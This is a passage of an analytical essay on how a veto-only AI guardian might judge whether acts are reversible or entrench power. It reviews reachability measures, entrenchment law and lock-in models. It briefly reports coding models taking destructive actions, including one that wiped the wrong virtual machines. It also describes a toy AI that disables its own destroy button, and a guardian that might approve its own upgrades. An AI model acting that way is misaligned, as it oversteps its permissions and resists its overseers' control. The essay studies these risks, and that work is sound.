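*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility to cope with this by comparing what an agent believes it could achieve before and after an act, instead of relying on the true state. Nayebi's design ranks this kind of caution fourth of five aims, below obedience, protection of the off switch and honesty, and above the task itself. Nayebi also proves that if an adversary can modify an agent at will, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever break its safety rules, although a check over a fixed, finite number of steps is feasible. People could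 therefore audit an altered AI guardian for a limited period ahead, but they could not rely on any general method to certify it forever.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is about how to choose the penalty's weight. Its method adjusts the penalty as results come in and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. This could work well for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions. It is less useful for a guardian, because a single violation could lose a galaxy even if the rate of violations stays within the limit.

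Other developers have given up measuring reachability and instead list which actions people can undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built something close to a small veto-only guardian. For each tool that an agent can use, a person records which other tool reverses it, how confident they are, and what the reversal loses, such as a cancellation fee. If they are fully confident and set the loss at 0.1, the action scores 0.9. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks anything that scores below 0.80 or lacks a complete way back.

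They tested it with six AI models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. On airline tasks, four of the six models did better with the veto, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Stronger models often did worse, and one fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the veto may have prevented enough harm to justify the lower scores. But the results suggest that a veto helps most when the decision-maker makes many mistakes, and hinders it when mistakes are rare.

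*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that someone can compensate for with effort or resources, and those that nobody can make good. It argues that only better tools, not a better planner, can make an act easier to undo. A guardian with a veto could encourage people to build such tools without ordering them to, since builders who want permission would have a reason to include a way to reverse what they do, such as a recall receiver on a probe.

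Returning to an earlier state may destroy what has been made since. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, then had a second writer change a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes kept that work, but was not possible when both edits affected the same line. People who repeal a charter after 200 years likewise have to deal with the marriages, debts and borders that grew up under it. Reachability measures whether they can return to a world without the charter, and discounting also accounts for how long that takes, but neither measures what they would have to destroy to get there.

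Interference has also appeared in commercial systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting changes, and rewarded it for leaving those changes in place. But a later system card describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, which had permission to delete three virtual machines, could not find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others instead. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

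Lists of reversible actions also require people to agree on the entries. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. This was not an independent check. Reasons for the differences included whether an outsider might have seen the result and who could carry out the repair. One disputed entry was closing a web browser, which the draft called hard to recover from and Sufi called irreversible. In their tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost text from a richer editor.

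## Applying reachability to a civilization: whose power, which states, what odds

In a gridworld, the programmer decides what the states are, who can move between them, and how often a move fails. Nobody has made those decisions for a civilization, and a guardian could not calculate reachability without them. A toy model with four states can show how much the guardian's verdicts would depend on those decisions.

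### The four-state model

Let O be an open world of independent countries, F a world federation, C a world under an unamendable charter, and E extinction. People can turn O into F and back again, and either can lead to C. All three can lead to E. E is the only other state reachable from C, and no other state is reachable from E.

From O, people can reach all four states, counting O itself. After signing the charter, they can reach only C and E. They have lost two states, so with O as the baseline and no discounting, the charter's relative reachability score is 2/4. Extinction leaves only E, so it scores 3/4.

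A more detailed description might list ten ways of drawing the borders in the open world. If countries can always redraw them, O becomes ten states, each reachable from the others, and the model has 13 states in all. The charter now scores 11/13 and extinction 12/13. The world is the same, but the charter looks almost as bad as extinction, and a guardian that blocks anything scoring above 0.6 would now block the charter instead of permitting it.

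A cruder description might record only population, wealth and technology. By those measures, the world is the same the day after the signing as the day before, so O and C are a single state and signing the charter eliminates no options in the model. That state still has a route to a federation, though nobody living under the charter could take it.

Dividing C also matters. If the charter comes in ten versions, one for each possible official religion, its score depends on whether people can change the religion after signing.

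| Description of the world | Charter | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| O split into ten | 11/13 = 0.85 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| O merged with C | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| C split into ten, and people can switch | 2/13 = 0.15 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| C split into ten, each permanent | 11/13 = 0.85 | 12/13 = 0.92 |

The average gives every state on the list the same weight, including extinction. If people made extinction impossible, they would lose one of the original four reachable states, and the guardian would score this achievement at 1/4, half as bad as the charter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, since people care about reaching some much more than others, and think a program could learn the weights from human feedback. That might work for a household robot whose owner can tell it which vase matters, but during a long reflection people would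 still be arguing about the weights.

### The bucket of water

How finely to divide the world into states depends partly on which differences people care about. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. The quickest way is to run straight through, kicking over a bucket of water in its path. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket afterwards. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of work. If the bucket holds the last bath water of somebody's dead husband, refilling it won't replace what was lost.

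The robot does the same thing to the same water each time, and only people's reasons for caring about the water differ. Armstrong adds that the robot cannot solve the problem by always leaving the bucket alone. Nearly every act does irreparable damage by some possible standard, so a robot that avoided all such damage would never move.

In a comment on the post, Turner objected that attainable utility does not try to work out what people care about, and that the robot would walk around the bucket because kicking it would set back most goals. Armstrong replied that sometimes the robot ought to kick the bucket, and that only human preferences distinguish those cases from the others. A guardian would face the same difficulty in judging a highway across a meadow, because the meadow might be a burial ground.

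Another commenter looked for a description based on physics alone. Two states could count as the same if they agree on every quantity that helps predict what the system will do next. Total energy helps, for example, but the position of one atom hardly does. If a nuclear reactor would explode without the right salts, this method detects the difference without asking anyone what they value. But it misses the bath water, and it might well miss the charter, because a free world and an obedient one could have equal populations and use equal amounts of energy.

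Describing every atom would avoid the need to choose a level of description, but it would again make every act irreversible. A coarser description needs a reason for ignoring some differences. Greaves (2023) meets this problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* when considering a definition based on objective chances. Chemistry, biology, psychology and social science describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear what would make one of them the right level, or whether any of them is.

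Krakovna and colleagues offer a version of reachability that gives partial credit of e^(−d) when people cannot reach a state but can reach another at distance d from it. In the four-state model, someone who thinks a charter changes little might put C at a distance of 0.1 from both O and F, which would give the charter a score of 0.05. Someone who puts the distance at 3 would get 0.48. The formula accepts either distance and provides no way to choose between them.

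Armstrong concludes that a measure of reversibility needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree that certain changes are small. A guardian's founders could therefore agree on a short list of differences that count, such as whether people are alive and whether they can change their laws.

If they disagreed about the list, they would need a rule for combining their descriptions. If the guardian could block any act that was irreversible on at least one party's description, it could block nearly everything, since one party could insist on describing states down to the exact molecules. If an act had to be irreversible on every party's description, a faction that wanted the charter could prevent a veto by describing O and C as the same state.

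### A 1 per cent chance of escape

So far the charter has been permanent. Suppose instead that there is no risk of extinction and that people under the charter have a 1 per cent chance each year of returning to the open world. They will wait 100 years on average, but they are certain to escape eventually. Undiscounted reachability is therefore 1, and the charter counts as fully reversible.

With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, an escape in year n counts for 0.99^n. Its probability is 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1), and adding up all the years gives:

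R(C; O) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.50

The risk of extinction also changes the undiscounted answer. If people under the charter also face a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, they escape first with probability 10/11, or about 0.91. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the probability falls to 0.50, the same as with discounting, because a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance each year that everything ends. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses this interpretation of discounting.

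A guardian could therefore take its discount factor from the real risk of extinction instead of choosing one. But humanity is supposed to be safe before the long reflection begins, so that risk would be low and the discount factor close to 1. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, the discount factor is about 0.9999 a year, and the charter's reversibility rises to 0.99. Even a charter that lasted 10,000 years on average would have a reversibility of about 0.50. The calculation also assumes that the chance of escape stays the same every year, though a regime may become harder to overturn as it ages.

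Greaves describes a worse case, a world dictatorship with only about a 1 per cent chance of ever falling. Under a test of whether escape is possible, the dictatorship would count as reversible, because the best futures can still be reached. Greaves also points out that nothing may be strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. If the chance of this were the same every year and time never ran out, humanity's return would eventually be certain, and extinction would count as reversible under undiscounted reachability.

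A guardian may be able to do without probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) sorts actions by the kind of recovery they allow. Recovery may be merely possible, guaranteed eventually but with no limit on its cost, or guaranteed within a fixed budget. In the paper's example, a shopping program can take an item out of its basket for one unit of cost. Once it has placed an order and the item has shipped, getting back to a full basket costs at least 12 units, with no upper limit, because the shop may keep selling out before the program can add the item again.

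The charter with a 1 per cent yearly chance of escape belongs with the order, because people who keep trying will eventually succeed, but nobody can say how many attempts they will need. A guardian could block every act that lacks a guaranteed budget for recovery, without estimating any probabilities. But that rule would also block ordinary laws, because each new parliament may have a good chance of repealing a bad tax, yet no number of elections makes repeal certain.

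### Whose best policy

The four-state model has no route from C back to O, and whether that is correct depends on who is trying to get back. A single country that defied a world charter might have to fight all the others, but if everyone on Earth stopped obeying the charter at once, it would end almost immediately. The formula for reachability uses the best available policy. In a gridworld, that policy can only belong to one program, but a guardian applying the formula to a civilization would have to specify whose abilities count.

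| Whose abilities count | Unamendable charter | AI that resists modification |
|---|---|---|
| One country acting alone | Irreversible | Irreversible, if copies run in other countries |
| All humanity acting together | Reversible at once | Reversible, while people control its electricity and chips |
| A later civilization with better technology | Reversible, if people can still coordinate | Depends on whether its technology outpaces the AI's |
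| Everyone, including the AI | Reversible at once | Reversible, since the AI could modify itself |

The last row is absurd, but it follows from taking the maximum over everything that anyone could do. Including the guardian's own abilities would be a similar mistake, because a veto-only guardian is not allowed to carry out repairs, so a change that only it could undo would never be undone.

Assuming that all humanity acts together is less absurd but still far too generous. In a note in *The Precipice*, Ord considers defining humanity's potential as the expected value if humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves replies that this leaves out the disasters people worry about. A permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because people will not act in the best possible way. If they did, soldiers would stop enforcing the dictatorship and it would end.

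Future technology makes the AI harder to classify. A later civilization might find a way to shut it down, but the AI would be improving too, and it might control which research people could do. Before anyone had built the AI, the guardian would have to predict whether people could ever shut it down.

People may lose the power to decide which future comes about even if every state of the world remains reachable. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied gridworlds in which an AI assistant helps one person while a bystander pursues other goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened later. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced this influence in between 27 and 96 per cent of the worlds they generated. They note that reachability measures would show no change if other agents could still bring about the same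 states. Similarly, an AI that governed the whole world could keep every future reachable while ignoring everyone's wishes about which to choose.

The older measures were built for purposes other than measuring human power. *Be Considerate* (2021) observes that a later version of reachability rewards an agent for its own ability to complete future tasks. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize reachability and attainable utility for the same reason, and try to measure what people can do. They model how people with a particular goal behave, including their habits, mistakes and expectations of each other, instead of assuming that people follow the best policy.

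Applying this method to the charter means estimating whether people who wanted to end it would succeed. This is better than assuming perfect cooperation. It is also better than predicting whether people will actually end the charter, because by that test a popular law that nobody wants to repeal would look irreversible.

The guardian would still need to know how many people must want the change. Heitzig and Potham measure each person's power separately, assuming that everyone else pursues a mixture of goals. One citizen can hardly ever repeal anything, so by this measure a tax law would look about as permanent as the charter. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the power of groups instead. The founders might then ask whether 60 per cent of adults, if they wanted to end an arrangement, could probably do so within 20 years. This test is fairly concrete, though the founders would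 have to choose both figures and define "probably".

An AI guardian built to protect human power might also resist modification. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, people can press a button that pauses an AI or one that destroys it. For most settings, the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive people of its help.

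### What the guardian would have to foresee

Exact relative reachability needs a reachability value for every pair of states, and a description with only 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10^15 states and 10^30 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. In the four-state model, the charter would score 0 if the guardian chose C and E as representatives, 1/3 if it chose F, C and E, and 1 if it chose O and F.

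The guardian also has to judge reversibility from the evidence it can find. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only the dictator's inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and reasonably expects to win. A guardian with the same evidence as the public would judge the takeover reversible. Anyone planning such a takeover would therefore have a reason to leave a visible way out that does not work.

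At the other extreme, there are consequences nobody can predict. Greaves notes that helping somebody across a road could change which people are later born, and so lead to a dictatorship a century later. But for all anyone can tell, not helping could do the same. A guardian can reasonably ignore effects that are equally unpredictable either way, because counting them would let it veto even ordinary acts like this one.

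If the guardian compares each act with doing nothing at that moment, it may get only one chance to notice a delayed effect. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door again, the wind will knock over a vase. The measure penalizes the agent for opening the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it open. A law that let an army automate its command might create the same problem. If the guardian failed to foresee a coup when parliament passed the law, the coup would later be part of the baseline.

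When the guardian cannot compute an answer, it needs a default. Blocking whatever it cannot assess would give it more power the less it understands, while permitting such acts would let people get around the veto by making their plans complicated. Canonaco and colleagues propose that a software agent should ask a human before doing anything without an acceptable guaranteed limit on how much recovery could require. A guardian could likewise refer doubtful cases to a vote, but the voters would then hold the real authority wherever the definition gives no answer.

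Their paper also contains a more useful idea for restraining a guardian, a quick test that deliberately underestimates the resources needed to undo an act. If even this estimate is over budget, the true amount must be too. If a guardian could block only acts that failed such a test, it would have to publish a reason that others could check. It would let some irreversible acts through, but as long as its model of the world was right, it would never block an act that people could have undone within the budget.

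### Protecting goals instead of states

The trouble over states can remain even if an agent is rewarded for being able to complete many possible future tasks, as in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper. The case for using tasks is that nobody cares about states as such. A broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. But the paper's tasks are to reach particular states, with each state equally likely to be the goal. When nothing depends on chance, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so splitting O into ten would change the charter's score just as before.

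Broader goals, such as "practise my religion" or "raise children", work better because many different states of the world can satisfy them, so redrawing the borders on a map adds no new goals. Heitzig and Potham allow such goals, and their AI needs no information about which ones people have. They measure power in bits. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits, so two goals give 1 bit and four give 2.

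But someone still has to write the list of goals. Suppose it contains 100 things people might want to buy and one political goal, to live under laws they can change. A charter that blocks only the political goal removes about 1 per cent of the list. If the list divides political freedom into 20 separate goals, the same charter removes 17 per cent. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can be distorted when some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to make every state a goal, but the measured loss then depends on how the states are divided. In the four-state model, the open world gives people 2 bits and the charter gives them 1. Splitting O raises the open world's figure to 3.7 bits, so the loss grows from 1 bit to 2.7.

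A neutral list also includes terrible goals. A treaty that permanently removed everyone's ability to engineer a plague would count as a loss of power, because somebody might want to release one. Such goals are easy to leave out when nearly everyone condemns them, but harder when people would be debating them during a long reflection, as with converting the whole world to one faith, creating new kinds of minds or ending all wild predation.

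Heitzig and Potham also have to decide whose goals count for more. They build in a strong aversion to inequality, with a parameter that sets its strength. If that parameter is 3 and eight people each have 1 bit of power, no gain for seven of them can make up for the eighth falling to zero. Many people would support this as a protection of individual rights, but others would think it lets one person block gains for everyone else. A guardian that used the formula would therefore be enforcing a moral position.

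Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and of the model's level of detail could lead to convenient but inaccurate models and "wishful thinking". An AI guardian that kept its own list of goals could block a rival's project for threatening a goal on the list, and approve its own next upgrade because every goal it had thought to include was still within reach.

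## Social entrenchment: when an arrangement can no longer be changed

Entrenchment protects a rule, a policy or a group in power against later change. Examples range from old-age pensions to the permanent tyranny that supporters of a long reflection fear most. An unamendable charter would last because soldiers enforced it, because officials would lose their posts without it, or because nobody could gather the votes to repeal it. The four-state model left out these causes and assumed that there was no way back.

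### Definitions of lock-in

Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of civilization's future becoming "almost impossible to change", so his definition depends on what people are able to do. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, rejects this definition because, as with reachability, someone would have to specify whose options count. That is hard if some of those involved are AI systems that people built to dislike certain changes. MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers may be able to change their society but never do so. He regards this as one of the central cases of lock-in, and a definition based on ability leaves it out.

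In its looser sense, lock-in means only that something stays stable for a long time. That would include the pyramids at Giza, which are about 4,500 years old, and the custom of working for a living. But a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust might not count, because it never becomes stable.

Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some point if its long-run form was notably uncertain before and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The probabilities are roughly those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. Another is when independent groups of space settlers leave in different directions, if this permanently ends any hope of worldwide coordination.

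Suppose four forms of world government each have a 25 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. A treaty that raises one form's chance to 97 per cent is clearly a lock-in event, and an election that raises it to 26 per cent is not. Someone has to choose a cut-off between those figures. MacAskill concludes that no clear line separates lock-in from other lasting effects, because nobody has defined "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it.

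MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if it could easily have gone differently, if its effects will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and if they predictably change how good the future will be. For example, if the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives, the winner's system of government may later change many times, but which country won could still affect the value of everything that follows. This idea is useful for someone deciding what to work on, but it suits a guardian less well because the guardian would have to know which futures are good.

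The definition based on uncertainty avoids that problem, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's opinions forever from the view of a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has reflected for so long. A long reflection is supposed to end in the second kind of stability. If it did, uncertainty about humanity's future would fall sharply, and the guardian could veto the conclusion.

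They also suggest a way around this, since an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. For a guardian, this leads back to the test of whether people who wanted to end an arrangement could do so. A thoughtful society would pass that test even if it never changed its mind.

### What used to bring arrangements to an end

Few regimes in history have been permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Finnveden and colleagues trace such endings to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion. Each of these adds to an arrangement's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

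Both Forethought papers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove most of these causes of change.

| Cause of change | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Treatments for ageing, or digital copies. In MacAskill's example, Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. |
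| The young disagree with the old | Parents and governments choose the values of new people and AI systems. |
| People change their minds | People alter their own brains or code, for example to make a religious belief unshakeable. |
| Officials reinterpret the rules | An AI enforces a constitution, and people reload its original version to check that later versions still agree with it. |
| Soldiers rebel | Loyal AI systems replace them. |
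| Foreigners invade | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes far cheaper than attack. |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | Researchers eventually discover everything there is to discover. |

Removing only one of these causes may not make an arrangement last much longer. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because coups and wars would continue. If an arrangement has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, and four causes contribute equally to that risk, removing three of them raises its average duration from 100 years to 400, but the remaining cause would still eventually end it.

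Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this would be feasible, not that people are likely to do it.

### The chance of lasting forever

Let h(t) be the hazard rate after t years. The chance that the arrangement lasts at least T years is:

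S(T) = exp(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫ h(t) dt, from 0 to T

H is the total hazard up to year T. If the hazard rate stays at 1 per cent a year, the arrangement's chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.99^1000, or 0.004 per cent. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and halves every 50 years, the total hazard never exceeds 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72. The arrangement's chance of lasting forever is then exp(−0.72), or about 49 per cent.

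| Hazard rate, starting at 1 per cent a year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Falls as 1/(100 + t) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years until it reaches 0.1 per cent | 58% | 23% | 0.003% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years without end | 58% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

This gives "permanent" an exact meaning. An arrangement has some chance of lasting forever if and only if its total hazard stays finite. A falling hazard rate doesn't guarantee this. For example, a yearly rate of 1/(100 + t) shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total still grows without limit.

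A guardian could not observe which kind of arrangement it was dealing with. The regimes in the last two rows of the table are identical for the first 166 years, so even perfect records from that period would not show which one was certain to fall. They differ only after that, and a guardian would have to veto an arrangement before its first year.

The guardian could look at how the regime works instead of at its record. Some dangers are easy to keep reducing. If people store a constitution on several computers, the chance that random faults corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as they add computers. Adding a few every 50 years could therefore keep halving that part of the hazard. But extra copies don't protect against a deliberate attack or a disaster that hits every copy at once.

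Taken strictly, the test would also leave the guardian almost nothing to veto, because it would probably classify every arrangement as temporary. A thermodynamic definition has the opposite problem, since it makes every act irreversible. If the yearly danger to an arrangement never shrinks, even if it is only one in a million, the total hazard is infinite and the arrangement eventually ends. Finnveden and colleagues mention two limits that even a very stable institution would face: alien civilizations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. They settle for lock-in that lasts at least millions of years, which is again a chosen time horizon.

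Even a finite total hazard gives only a probability that the arrangement will last forever. That probability is 87 per cent if the hazard rate halves every ten years, and 6 per cent if it halves every 200 years. Someone would have to decide how large a chance of permanent rule is too large.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Rulers who start with only temporary power may be able to make it permanent in stages. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 likely, and then use the 20 to secure 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. The leaders may begin without a grand plan and only later start locking in particular laws or values.

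If each stage succeeds with a probability of 90 per cent, the leaders have a 48 per cent chance of completing seven stages, which would take them past 1,000 years, and a 17 per cent chance of completing 17 stages and passing a million years. Their rule would be certain to end eventually, because the chance of completing every stage approaches zero as the number of stages grows. To have a chance of lasting forever, they must make the later stages safer. If the risk of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

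A guardian that judged one step at a time might miss this. The first step gives a government ten secure years, about as long as two parliamentary terms. If the guardian may block only arrangements meant to last more than 50 years, it has no grounds to object until the fourth step, which begins in year 70 and is meant to last 80 years. By then the leaders might control the police, the factories and the guardian's own budget. Even a guardian strong enough to resist them could only block their next step. It could not order an election, and the leaders might not need to take any further step that it could block.

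MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for indefinite rule, and that a group could perhaps pass it today. To stop such a group in time, the guardian would have to forecast the whole sequence of events leading from the group's early success to indefinite rule, and act on that forecast. But many ordinary political successes could begin such a sequence. Every party that wins an election, for instance, hopes to use its term to win the next one. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders may turn out to have shaped the very long-run future, which a guardian in 1787 could hardly have known.

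The same process could produce a long reflection. MacAskill suggests that a leading country might pause AI development for a month, then extend the pause as its leaders realised how much they still had to learn. A world convention might likewise spend a month writing a constitution that people would renegotiate after a year. A commenter replied that a world gradually sliding into lock-in could also look like a series of ever longer conventions. But the commenter added that people's motives may change during a pause, whereas the dictators in the example want power throughout. A guardian that measured only the length of each stage would treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, it would have to check whether people could still refuse the next extension.

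### Formal and functional entrenchment

American lawyers have long tried to stop politicians from making their victories permanent. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) argue that courts and scholars have focused on formal entrenchment, in which politicians change the rules for elections, repeal or constitutional amendment. For example, a ruling party may redraw voting districts to favour itself or pass a statute that forbids its own repeal.

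Politicians can get the same result through functional entrenchment, by changing who has the power to resist. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which usually help Democrats win elections. It exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Social Security, the American state pension, has no special legal protection, but it created a large group of recipients who defend it at every election. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this and boasted that no "damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

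An arrangement can last without being entrenched. Laws against murder have lasted because nearly everyone still wants them. According to Levinson and Sachs, people who call Social Security entrenched believe that a majority today might not vote to create it in its present form, but that its defenders are strong enough to keep it. Such a claim depends on a baseline for how difficult political change would ordinarily be.

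One baseline for judging entrenchment is what the majority now wants. By that standard, much of American law is entrenched, because majorities often fail to get the changes they want. Levinson and Sachs cite research in which a change supported by three-quarters of Americans had only a 39 per cent chance of becoming law. Another baseline is how difficult the arrangement was to create. On this measure, the United States Constitution may not be entrenched at all, since both its adoption and its amendment required more than simple majorities. But many ordinary policies become harder to repeal than they were to pass, because people come to depend on them. The tax deduction on mortgage interest created a powerful group of homeowners and lenders, though Congress apparently never planned for it to.

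Labour law shows how hard it is to say what counts as entrenchment. A law that helps unions strengthens Democrats, and one that weakens them strengthens Republicans. Even leaving the law alone can look like entrenchment to whichever party wanted a change. Levinson and Sachs doubt whether the concept has any clear boundary once it extends beyond formal rules. A guardian that used this broader concept would have grounds to give an opinion on almost every bill.

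They also take voters' preferences as given, however people came to have them. That is reasonable for an American court, but it would fail badly against one of the mechanisms in the table, in which a regime designs its citizens to love it. The majority then gets exactly what it wants, so by this standard the regime is not entrenched. A guardian could examine how people acquired their preferences, but it would then be judging schools, churches and advertising.

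### Seven voters and a speed limit

Formal entrenchment is easier to measure. Gilbert's *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* models it with seven voters who each have a favourite policy. Suppose they are choosing a speed limit, and their favourites are 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 miles per hour. Each votes for whichever of two proposals is closer to their favourite.

| Votes needed to change the limit | Limits that will stay in place |
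|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 50 |
| 5 of 7 | 45 to 55 |
| 6 of 7 | 40 to 60 |
| 7 of 7 | 35 to 65 |
| No number is enough | Any limit |

If changing the limit takes five votes, a limit of 45 stays in place because only four voters want a higher one and only two want a lower one. The wider the range of limits that would stay in place once set, the more power the people who set the first limit have over everyone who comes later.

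The range also depends on how much people disagree. If all seven favourites lay between 48 and 52, even a unanimity rule would protect only limits within that band. The same clause can therefore entrench a law deeply in one country and hardly at all in another. Gilbert compares Alabama and Japan, which have nearly identical amendment rules. Alabama's constitution was gaining about eight amendments a year, while Japan had not amended its constitution since adopting it after the Second World War. A guardian could not tell from a charter's wording alone how hard it would be to change.

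Gilbert adds some functional entrenchment to the model by treating a powerful lobby as an extra voter with a veto. If politicians won't change Social Security without the consent of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, a wider range of pension policies will stay in place. This works only if someone can identify the lobby and what it wants.

A law can also change often without becoming what most people want. In another of Gilbert's examples, a tax stands at 1 per cent and three legislators would prefer 2, 10 and 20 per cent. A majority could raise it to 10. If the vote must be unanimous, the first legislator will accept 2 per cent but nothing as high as 3. If each legislator's preferred rate then rises by a point a year, they may also raise the tax by a point a year, and two of the three will always think it much too low. People could likewise amend a world charter for centuries while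 it remained far from what most of them wanted, so a guardian could not treat a record of amendments as proof that people could reverse the charter.

### Clauses that forbid their own repeal

The last row of the speed-limit table is the only one that allows no change, however many people agree. Gilbert leaves such complete entrenchment out of the analysis, but it seems to provide the clear test a guardian needs, because the guardian could find an unamendable clause by reading the charter before anyone signed it. Levinson and Sachs, who are sceptical about most other tests, accept that statutes forbidding their own repeal are easy to identify.

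In practice, clauses that forbid amendment have often failed to make an arrangement permanent. In 1665 the king of Denmark and Norway issued a law meant to establish absolute monarchy for all time, but Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and Denmark in 1849. John Locke's 1669 constitution for the colony of Carolina was meant to remain "sacred and unalterable" forever, but the colonists' assembly never ratified it. In 1884 France banned any proposal to abolish its republican form of government. In July 1940, after the German invasion, its parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain, ending the Third Republic. Honduras limited its presidents to one term and forbade anyone to amend the limit. Its Supreme Court set the limit aside in 2015, and the sitting president ran again in 2017 and stayed in office.

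Courts have enforced other such clauses, though often not as their drafters intended. In *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, Hein studied 114 decisions by European supreme and constitutional courts from 1945 to 2016. Some of the clauses banned amendment, while others only made it harder than usual. The courts used them to strike down an amendment in 28 cases. Hein judges that only about a third of these rulings helped protect essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and that most illegitimately restricted democratic self-government. In 2008, for example, Turkey's Constitutional Court relied on an unamendable commitment to secularism to strike down amendments that would have let university students wear headscarves. Within a few years, universities had largely stopped enforcing their headscarf bans.

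A clause that forbids amendment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for permanence. Drafters could also avoid a veto on such clauses by requiring every country to consent to any amendment, which would prevent change almost as well. Levinson and Sachs warn that politicians who cannot use formal entrenchment will turn to functional methods, and that this may produce worse policy. To protect a climate law from repeal, for example, legislators might choose tradeable pollution permits over a simpler carbon tax, because companies that owned permits would defend the system.

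A ban on unamendable clauses might still be worth having. It would restrict people very little, since they could still make clauses very hard to amend, and it would give the guardian almost no discretion. The ban would become more valuable if AI systems could enforce unamendable clauses exactly as written, because a country in Honduras's position could no longer rely on a sympathetic court to set them aside.

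### The six test actions

To apply entrenchment to the test actions, someone has to choose figures. Suppose an act counts as irreversible if it would probably leave people unable to end the resulting arrangement for 1,000 years, even if most of them wanted to.

| Test action | Would it entrench an arrangement for 1,000 years? |
|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes | Yes, if the first group to reach a star system can cheaply keep everyone else out |
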